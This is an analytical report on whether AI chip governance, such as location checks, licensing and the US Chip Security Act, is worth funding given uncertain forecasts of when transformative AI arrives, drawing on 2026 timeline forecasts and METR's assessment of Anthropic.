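# The Expected Value of AI Chip Governance When AI Timelines Are Uncertain

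## What chip governance is and how its expected value is worked out

AI chip governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the processors it runs on. Some measures require no changes to the chips. US export controls, for instance, restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. Newer proposals would change the chips themselves, or the software locked into them, so that a chip could report its location, prove what it is computing, or stop working without a valid licence. These features take time to design, write into law and build into enough chips to matter. They may not be widespread before transformative AI arrives, which raises the question of whether they are worth paying for today.

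Transformative AI means AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Forecasters often date slightly different milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across most mental work, or the full automation of AI research. A date for one milestone does not apply to the others. The date matters a great deal for chip governance. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, a chip feature that becomes common in 2034 will be too late to help governments handle it, but if it arrives in 2045, the feature could have been in force for a decade.

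### Why chips are a point of control

An AI chip is a processor that can do a very large number of multiplications at once, which is most of the work in training and running a neural network. This kind of computing power is usually called "compute". The largest developers connect more than a hundred thousand AI chips to train one system. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, counts the chips in units of the H100, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025.

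Large training runs need thousands of chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide. Chips are also easy to count, and a seller can refuse to ship them, whereas anyone who has a dataset, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that a small number of firms dominate several key steps in the chip supply chain.

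AI chip production is highly concentrated. Nvidia leads in design, the Taiwanese company TSMC in fabrication, and the Dutch company ASML in the machines that print the circuits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers sales by five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, found that company leaders consistently say manufacturing capacity limits their expansion. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A rule aimed at high-end data-centre AI chips would not affect most electronics, since these chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, according to a figure cited in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*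 (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025).

### What the mechanisms are meant to do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature in or attached to an AI chip that lets someone verify or limit the chip's use. It doesn't have to involve a new chip. O'Gara and colleagues include features that a manufacturer could add by updating firmware (the low-level software that controls a device) and features in the network equipment that links chips together. They describe four main kinds of mechanism.

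Location verification lets an owner show that a chip is still where it should be and has not gone to a country under export controls. Workload attestation lets an outsider check a developer's claim about a computation, such as how much compute a training run used, without seeing the model or the data. A protected area of the chip, which its user cannot secretly alter, measures the computation and produces a report that the outsider can check. A third mechanism verifies how many chips a developer has linked by fast connections, and could cap the number.

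Licensing goes further, because it can stop the chip from working. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a design in which every high-end chip carries a security module that checks for an up-to-date licence key. The manufacturer or a regulator renews the key periodically, but withholds renewal if the chip has been smuggled or its owner refuses a legally required check. The module then blocks the chip from operating. CNAS compares this to the product keys that unlock commercial software.

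Much of the technology for chip governance already exists. Apple uses on-chip mechanisms to keep unauthorised applications off the iPhone, and Google uses them to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. Commercial versions generally lack protection against a rich and skilled owner who can work on the chip in a laboratory. Such protection can be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find, or tamper-proof, meaning that the mechanism withstands interference by a well-resourced owner even without inspections. Tamper-evident mechanisms should be quicker to achieve, but they depend on somebody having the right to inspect the chips.

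Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the lower standard is the right one even against states. A national laboratory could open and rewire a single chip, but doing so to thousands would cost too much, so it may be enough for an attack to leave evidence, much as in international nuclear inspection. He thinks the more serious threat from a state is a back door inserted at the factory, which would spread through a whole production run.

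### Three stages of lead time

Lead time is the time between starting work on a mechanism and having it in force on enough chips to matter. It has three stages, which can overlap.

The mechanisms must first be developed. Ansari sorted 20 of them by readiness and found that they varied widely. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show who is using how many chips, and software for tracking chips' location is nearly usable. Metering computation on the chip and enforcing licences in hardware still need research, and these are among the mechanisms an international treaty would depend on most. CNAS estimated that on-chip mechanisms would take months to develop and deploy in the most optimistic case and years in the most likely one. Estimates for the secure versions run to 4 years for development and another 4 for deployment.

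The next stage is a legal requirement. Few buyers would choose a chip that someone else can switch off, so such a mechanism is unlikely to spread far unless governments require or reward it. CNAS suggested promising chip firms better access to export markets if they build in the security features, which would give the firms a reason to fund the research. Few governments would have to agree, because a small group of allied countries covers the supply chain for the most advanced chips. Governments could also require the features before knowing exactly what they will use them for, since the features can stay inactive until needed.

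Then the mechanism has to spread through the installed stock. Coverage is the share of the world's relevant computing power that has a working mechanism at a given date. A rule for new chips does not affect old ones, which must be either replaced or retrofitted with the mechanism. As *Can hardware save us from software* points out, that task grows with every chip that leaves the factory without the mechanism. Once the rule is in force, however, rapid growth in the stock raises coverage faster. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, chips less than a year old supply about two-thirds of the total. A firmware update can skip most of this stage if the chips already in use have the features it relies on.

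Because of this delay, O'Gara and colleagues conclude that technical research on these mechanisms "cannot be purely reactive". A government that commissions a secure chip only after an emergency begins will wait years for it.

### Why a single date is the wrong input

An AI timeline is a view about when transformative AI will arrive, usually given as a year. Writers on AI governance had begun to sort their advice into strategies for people with short timelines and strategies for people with long ones when, around 2022, a reader of one such essay objected that nobody should have "a timeline" in this sense. The reader argued that the timing is so uncertain that the only defensible view is a distribution, meaning a probability for each year. People quote the median of their distribution as shorthand and then argue as though it were their whole view. Yet moving the median by two years may change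 the probability of arrival by any particular date by only a few percentage points. It would be better to ask which strategies will have helped if AI arrives in 2030, and likewise for other dates.

The essay's author largely accepted this for big funders, who can spread money over many possibilities. He thought it too demanding for one person or a small organisation, and preferred that they use a working deadline. That division seems fair, and chip governance falls mostly on the funders' side, since the question is usually whether a portfolio should include the work at all.

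Two forecasters can share a median date for transformative AI and still have good reason to value a chip mechanism differently. For example, both might give a 50% chance that transformative AI will arrive by 2031, but one is nearly certain it will arrive between 2029 and 2033, while the other gives a 30% chance that it will arrive after 2040. If a chip mechanism will not be widespread until 2036, the first forecaster should think it almost worthless, while the second should think it has at least a 30% chance of being ready in time.

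Real forecasts look more like the second. The philosopher Toby Ord gives an example in *Broad Timelines*, an article published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines, thinks 2028 is the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives only a 27% chance that this will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and he leaves a 10% chance that it is more than 25 years away. Ord does the same calculation for a book of his own, which would need about five years to have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would have with no deadline.

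### The formula

A chip mechanism is more complicated than a book, because it reaches the world's chips gradually and needs governments to act. The calculation has the same shape:

The expected value of chip governance is a sum over all possible arrival dates for transformative AI, minus the cost of the policy. The term for each date is the probability that transformative AI arrives then, multiplied by the mechanism's coverage by then, the chance that governments adopt the policy, and the value of having the mechanism in that world.

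In symbols, with t standing for the arrival date:

EV = Σₜ [ P(t) × C(t) × A(t) × V(t) ] − K

P(t) is the timeline distribution. Published forecasts and surveys of experts supply it, with the complication that they date different milestones.

C(t) is coverage at date t, assuming governments adopt the policy. This assumption avoids counting the political risk twice in the sum. C(t) stays at or near zero until the first chips with a working mechanism are in use, and then rises. The timing depends on the mechanism. Location checks, the subject of a US bill called the Chip Security Act, could be deployed largely as software, whereas tamper-resistant hardware spreads only as new chips replace old ones.

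A(t) is the chance that chip governance is adopted if transformative AI arrives at time t. This chance depends on t because a later arrival leaves more time for politics to change, though there is public debate about whether the change would favour chip policy. Someone deciding whether to fund a campaign or a laboratory needs to know how much their effort would add to the chance of adoption, since governments might have acted anyway. Tractability is the usual term for how likely an effort is to get a policy adopted.

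V(t) is the difference in value between a world where the mechanism is in full force when transformative AI arrives and the same world without it. V(t) could be negative. Ansari warns that a weak mechanism may create a false sense of security and delay better ones, and that authoritarian governments could abuse central control over compute and the largest AI firms could capture it. Multiplying V by C implies that half coverage is worth half as much as full coverage. This is a simplification, because half coverage is worth much less if the uncovered half is enough for a dangerous training run.

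K is the cost, counting money, researchers' time, and what the same people could have done instead. Records of what funders have supported give some idea of its size.

The product of C, A and V is leverage, the expected impact of an effort if transformative AI arrives at a given time, regardless of how likely that time is. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor distinguish leverage from the probability of each arrival time in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note they describe as rough. Their estimates of the future's value under earlier and later arrival are the closest published equivalent to figures for V(t), although they date their scenarios by when AI research is fully automated.

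### What follows for slow mechanisms

The sum can be split into short timelines, in which transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030, and long timelines, in which it arrives later. For a mechanism that takes most of a decade to put in place, C(t) is close to zero at every date in the short timelines. Because the factors are multiplied, the terms for those dates are also close to zero, however valuable the mechanism would have been. Almost all of its expected value therefore comes from long timelines, and depends heavily on how probable they are and how tractable the policy is in them. A mechanism that can be deployed as a software update has value in both short and long timelines.

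The later arrival of advanced AI helps chip governance only up to a point. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that other countries could eventually build their own chip industries, which would remove the control that a concentrated supply chain now offers. It also notes that better algorithms may reduce the compute that dangerous AI requires, so that a regulator has to monitor more and smaller groups of chips. Both developments would reduce coverage even as the spread of new chips increases it. Ansari thinks the hardest mechanisms may take about as long to develop and deploy as the supply chain stays concentrated. If he is right, slow mechanisms would help most if advanced AI arrives within a limited period some way after 2030. A forecast that puts most of its long-timeline probability in the 2050s would then favor these mechanisms less than its total long-timeline probability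 suggests.

A funder who expects transformative AI before 2030 can still have reason to support chip governance work as a hedge, because it pays off in worlds the funder thinks less likely. Under the formula, leverage in worlds where AI arrives later must be high enough to make up for their lower probability, compared with spending the same money on the worlds the funder expects.

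## How much probability forecasts put after 2030

Forecasts published in 2026 put anywhere from under 10% to about 80% of their probability after 2030. Part of that gap is disagreement about how fast AI will improve. Much of the rest arises because forecasters are predicting different events, such as the automation of programming or a doubling in the pace of science. In November 2026, evidence from inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, led several forecasters to move their dates sharply earlier, so figures from that summer may no longer reflect the forecasters' views.

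### The shortest timelines

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes detailed forecasts for several AI milestones. The automated coder milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The superhuman AI researcher milestone is reached when the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-expert-dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone is the closest to transformative AI, although it is defined by an AI's capabilities rather than its effects on the world.

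In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated when the automated coder would arrive by extrapolating three trends. One was the leading AI company's revenue. Another was the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Their favourite was coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. In its simplest form, the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19:

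5 months × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model is more complex, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027, with a 90% chance of arrival by April 2030. He therefore gave less than a 10% chance of arrival after 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after October 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029.

These three people used the same model, but their forecasts differ widely because they entered different estimates and trusted the model to different degrees. Lifland moved his forecast later to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Halstead's version gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. According to the same AI Futures Project post, he thought this was too confident and cut the figures to 60% and 80%.

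Less than three months later, the group revised its forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, and the group inferred that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028.

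The group checked the new date in several ways. Extending recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try next, put the superhuman researcher in the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's record of how much research it had automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group also ran its full model and kept only the simulated histories that matched the 1.7 figure, which gave a median of February 2027. These checks agree fairly well but aren't independent, because most rely on about a year of data from one company. The group published in a hurry and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

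The November forecast limits how much probability can fall after 2030. At the midpoint of the 35–65% range, half the probability falls after 2027. Some of that half must go to 2028–2030, which leaves less than half for later years.

### Broader forecasts

Toby Ord gives a much later median, 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. His milestone is AI that is powerful enough to take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. In his March 2026 Forethought article, Ord begins his case for such a wide spread by pointing to the persistent disagreement among well-informed people. He argues that anyone with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that the peers who disagree are seeing things more clearly. He adds that many of these experts, including Kokotajlo, have wide distributions too. Ord repeated the 2038 median in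 an August interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months.

This is a good argument for a wide distribution, but it doesn't establish where the median should be. If Ord's distribution should be wide because his peers disagree, then he also has a reason to move his median earlier when they move theirs earlier together, as several did in November. His figures predate that shift.

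The forecast from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, falls between those of Ord and the AI Futures Project. The newsletter article *AGI Timelines* reports that Metaculus's median for AGI was 2031 in February 2026, with a 25% chance of arrival by 2027. The median had been 2032 or 2033 for most of the previous year.

Older estimates put transformative AI later than recent ones do. One well-known estimate, summarised on the blog Cold Takes, was based on the computing power needed to train a model the size of a human brain. It gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance by 2036 and about 50% by 2055. That left almost 90% of the probability after 2036, so a mechanism with a ten-year lead time would have seemed likely to be ready well before it was needed. Large surveys of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 also found long timelines, though the forecasts shortened by about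 30% between the two.

The table compares the 2026 forecasts. An asterisk marks a figure taken from a chart, and "about" in the last two columns marks an interpolation between published points. The November entry is the middle of the published range.

| Source | Date | Milestone | Median | Probability after 2030 | Probability after 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | End of 2027 | Below 50% | Below 50% |
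| Kokotajlo, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027* | Under 10%* | Under 10%* |
| Halstead, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2029* | About 35% | Just under 20% |
| Lifland, in Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | Automated coder | January 2030* | A little under 50%* | Between 10% and 50%* |
| Kokotajlo, in Forethought | March 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 2030 | A little under 50% | About 27%* |
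| Metaculus, in *AGI Timelines* | February 2026 | AGI | 2031* | 50% or a little more* | Under 50%* |
| Ord, in Forethought | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | About 80% | About 60% |

### Why the figures differ

Some of the spread comes from forecasts using different milestones. An AI that beats top experts at everything can also write code, so a consistent forecaster must give it at least as high a chance of arriving after 2030 as an automated coder. The August figures are therefore minimums for the same forecaster's probability that transformative AI arrives after 2030. The distance between the minimum and the right figure depends on how quickly one milestone leads to the next. Halstead's simulations allowed for a gap of many years between the automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI. He then shortened some of the longest gaps because the model left out AI's help in designing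 and making chips.

Ord's milestone, transformative AI, is even harder to reach because AI must be changing the pace of science, which involves laboratories, factories and regulators as well as software. A chip mechanism that arrives too late for the automated coder might therefore be ready in time for transformative AI. That would be less useful if the most dangerous period comes earlier, while companies are automating their own research.

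Forecasters also differ in what they assume about politics. Since August the AI Futures Project has stated its forecasts on the condition that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, which its members had not done consistently before. A funder needs the overall probability that AI will arrive after 2030, including cases where companies or governments slow it down. Suppose a forecaster puts 30% on arrival after 2030 if nobody intervenes, and thinks there is a 20% chance of an intervention that delays arrival past 2030. The overall probability is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 44%. Chip governance could itself raise this probability, because a slowdown is easier to agree on when it can be verified. The policy would then be more likely to have time to work.

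Forecasts also depend on method. Extrapolating a trend produces a definite date, but that date is sensitive to the rate of growth and to the level that counts as arrival. People asked for their judgement can consider obstacles that a trend line leaves out, but their habits of thought also affect their answers. Recently, people who expected fast progress have been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give less weight to the late median dates in older surveys. It's weaker evidence about Ord's forecast, since much of the probability he puts on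 later dates reflects possible obstacles that 18 months of rapid progress might not have reached yet.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved forecasts more than any other evidence that year. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, studied figures on compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

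The range around that doubling runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why a doubling in the pace of AI progress could be dramatic. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as better algorithms, so doubling its pace through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Better algorithms in turn depend on both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by roughly the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10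 because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. If each improvement in AI speeds up the work on the next, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would leave very little probability after 2030.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, disputes the size of the effect. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but not faster growth in the compute that Anthropic uses for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more of this compute as they become more productive. Tadepalli also finds the implied speed-up in labour hard to believe. He calculates that a company whose researchers worked 7 times faster would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40% of headcount, which implies a speed-up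 of about 1.3 times. This probably understates the total effect, because OpenAI asked about giving up its newest AI for an older model and not about working without AI, but it is still far below 7.

Another of Tadepalli's objections matters more for chip governance. METR's assessment concerns the automation of AI research and contains no evidence on how quickly that would lead to AI that surpasses experts in every field. People with long timelines often accept that AI research may soon be automated but expect this next step to be slow, perhaps because it needs data from the outside world that research cannot replace. Someone who already expected such obstacles to hold AI back until the 2030s can therefore accept all of METR's findings and barely change the probability they put after 2030, whereas someone who expects automated research to lead quickly to everything else should lower theirs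 a lot.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Unless there was a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel's earlier median forecast was 2032 for AI that learns on the job as easily as a person.

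### Time horizons

METR's broader report followed on 20 November. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025.

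A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold each year. If the trend held, the horizon would pass a full working year before the end of 2028 and reach well over a century of one person's labour by the end of 2030. Anyone who thinks time horizons track the ability to automate AI research should therefore put little of that milestone's probability after 2030.

METR's time horizon trend looks fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, and one kind of systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3. At the current rate, horizons grow by that factor in about four months, so the error hardly affects the probability after 2030. A bias that grew with task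 length would matter more. For example, the human testers may have been stronger on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check.

It is less clear that every tenfold increase is an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs from 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AIs than tasks that take 2 minutes, so models could cross that range with little improvement. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Current models are well past the 30-minute mark, which is mildly reassuring for extrapolating the recent trend, at least within the range of task lengths tested.

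The larger doubt is that the tasks leave out work whose results are hard to check. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training it to choose a research direction is harder because success may take months to confirm. If transformative AI depends on that kind of judgement, the software trend is weak evidence about whether it arrives before or after 2030.

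However, judgement may not lag for long. In the August post from the AI Futures Project, Halstead cited preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, though only on problems with checkable answers. Poor judgement in late 2026 is also weak evidence about 2030. A forecaster who takes METR's findings on judgement seriously should mostly move probability from 2027 to the few years after it. Moving much of it beyond 2030 would require a reason to think judgement will improve far more slowly than the other skills.

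### What happens as years pass without arrival

A timeline distribution changes even if nothing happens. Each year that ends without transformative AI rules out the part of the distribution that fell in that year, and the remaining probabilities must grow so that they again add up to 100%. For any year Y up to 2030:

P(after 2030, given no arrival by the end of Y) = P(after 2030) ÷ P(after Y)

Forethought divides Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast by US presidential term. He gave top-expert-dominating AI a 28% chance of arriving in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next term, 13% in the term after that, and 24% later.

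Suppose January 2029 comes with no such AI, and Kokotajlo has learned nothing else. He drops the 28% he had put on the period before then and divides each remaining figure by 0.72. His probability for the next term rises to 49%, for the one after to 18%, and for everything later to 33%. His probability for after 2030, which was a little under half, say 48%, rises to 48 ÷ 72, or about two-thirds.

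If the forecast AI has not arrived by 2029, that is also evidence about which forecaster to trust. Someone who initially gave equal weight to Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution and Ord's would then shift slightly towards Ord, from 50% to about 56% on their published figures, because Ord had thought it more likely that AI would not arrive by then.

In practice, other news during the year can easily outweigh this effect. No superhuman AI researcher arrived during the first eleven months of 2026, yet forecast timelines mostly became shorter. By April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and in August it moved to November 2027. A year of disappointing progress would push forecasts later and could also make them less certain. The AI Futures Project has pointed out that when progress slows, the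 remaining probability spreads over more years, partly because compute and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly later on.

A funder who waits for more evidence about timelines before starting work on a slow chip mechanism risks finishing it too late. If development and deployment take eight years, work that starts in January 2027 finishes in January 2035, while work that starts in January 2029 finishes in January 2037. In the updated version of Kokotajlo's distribution, roughly 9% of the probability falls between the two finish dates. A funder who waited until 2029 would have better reason to believe in long timelines, but the mechanism would not be ready for timelines that end in that two-year window.

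## Location checks and the Chip Security Act

Location checks could be in force sooner than any other hardware-enabled mechanism. They can run as software on many existing chips. In addition, by early December 2026 the US Congress was close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a location check or a substitute. The first requirement would probably take effect by the end of 2027, early enough to matter in many short timelines but not in the shortest.

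### How a location check works

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a very quick reply must come from nearby. The check needs a trusted server at a known place and a chip with a secret key that its owner can't copy. It has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a timer.
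2. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
4. The server converts the time into a maximum distance.

The signal has to go out and come back, so the chip can be no further away than half the distance the signal could cover in that time:

maximum distance = round-trip time × 200 km per ms ÷ 2

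A round trip of 1 ms means the chip is within about 100 km of the server. The signature shows that the reply came from that chip, and the random challenge stops the owner from preparing a reply in advance. The server measures the time, so the check doesn't rely on the chip's clock.

The check gives the chip's maximum distance from the server, not its position. Indirect cable routes and busy networks delay the reply, so a chip usually seems further away than it is. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, and several servers in different places can narrow down the area. The chip also has to sign quickly, because taking 5 ms to produce a signature would add 500 km to the maximum distance.

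A rough limit on a chip's distance from a server is often enough to catch smugglers. Suppose a company has permission to use a chip in Singapore, and a server there gets a reply from it in 10 ms. The chip must be within 1,000 km of the server, so it can't be in mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away. If the permitted location were in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border, the server would have to be much nearer to the chip and the reply much faster to rule out China. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At that accuracy, the method can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres.

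The equipment for location checks is cheap by the standards of an industry where designing a leading AI chip costs more than $500 million. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts the firmware update for fast location checks at under $1 million. A worldwide network of 100 to 500 trusted servers would cost another $2.5–12.5 million a year. These estimates leave out the staff who would run the audits and handle the alarms, and the network did not exist when CSIS wrote the analysis.

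### What the check can and cannot detect

A location check is meant to detect diversion, which is when somebody ships a chip to an approved country and then moves it to a forbidden one. CSIS cites estimates that more than a million of Nvidia's deliberately downgraded chips have reached China through grey markets since October 2022. Huawei also allegedly used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A check on exported Nvidia chips would help with the grey-market trade but not with Huawei's alleged use of front companies.

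Critics quoted by CSIS argue that a smuggler could fool the check by adding artificial delays or routing traffic through another computer. This is a serious problem for a system that estimates where a chip is, but much less so for one that only sets a maximum distance, because delays and detours make the chip look further away and so make it fail the test. To pass from a forbidden country, the smuggler would need to tamper with the server, or extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the server. Protecting the key from a skilled owner depends on tamper resistance, which takes far longer to improve than software. A private radio link would also help the smuggler a little, since radio signals travel about 50% faster than signals in fibre, but a regulator could allow for that by treating a 1 ms reply as a limit of 150 km instead of 100 km.

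A missing reply is harder to interpret than a slow one. AI chips have no internet connection of their own, and some data centres deliberately keep their machines offline. CSIS adds that the largest cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China or in a box in a warehouse. The check is therefore most useful for choosing where to send inspectors. If 50,000 chips in a country reply and 2,000 don't, an inspector has a much shorter list to work through.

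Even a perfect location check can't show what a chip is computing or for whom. A chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor, as CSIS points out, and a Chinese company that can rent a chip abroad has less need to smuggle one. Nor can a regulator use a location check to detect that a developer has begun a dangerous training run. Location checks can still help keep chips away from developers whom the US government wants to slow down, and they could provide a reliable list of chip locations for a future treaty. But in the formula for expected value, V(t), the value of having the mechanism in force, is lower for location checks than for a mechanism that can verify or stop a training run.

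### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia already has software of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers who want to monitor their chips across several data centres. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) describes it as a free, open-source service that maps a customer's chips, monitors their health and uses cryptography to check that nobody has altered them. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the software estimates location partly from how long messages take to travel.

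On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "non-US Neocloud providers" to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, so the requirement does not cover the overseas data centres of the biggest American cloud companies or firms that buy chips for their own use.

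The tool covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips at the time. Even if each were as powerful as five H100s, they would provide only 2.5% of the AI compute that manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures. The total sold has grown since.

Coverage could rise quickly, because Nvidia can make the software a condition of sale without waiting for a law. Before the announcement, it had reportedly begun to require cloud providers in Southeast Asia to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). But Nvidia gave no start date for the November requirement and, according to Voltgrid News, didn't specify which chips it covers or what happens to a customer who refuses. The cryptographic part works only on Nvidia's two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so older chips can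 offer weaker evidence at best.

Fleet Intelligence also depends on the customer's cooperation, and a smuggler has no reason to install it. The tool can still expose smuggling if Nvidia or the government checks which of the chips Nvidia sold aren't reporting, and then asks about them. In its announcement, Nvidia promises data for audits but doesn't describe such a check.

Buyers may resist chip tracking less than critics expected. CSIS warned that customers could turn to foreign suppliers if American chips came with built-in surveillance. It compared the plan to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government encryption scheme that let officials obtain the keys and drove customers to foreign products. More recently, in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Yet a sales executive at International Computer Concepts,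 an American company that sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for their chips. He was more worried about delays from new export rules. He is only one seller, but his reasoning probably applies widely while AI chips are scarce. If good alternatives appear, customers will be more likely to switch, as CSIS warned.

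### How the bill reached the defence act

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It applied to the powerful data-centre chips already under export controls and left out consumer hardware. Exporters would have had to add location verification within 180 days and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Commerce and Defense departments would then have studied stronger mechanisms, such as tamper protection or a way to limit a chip's performance. According to CSIS, the bill avoided language suggesting a mandatory "kill switch".

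The industry mainly objected that the plan might not work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". CSIS noted that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years, longer than the six months the bill allows.

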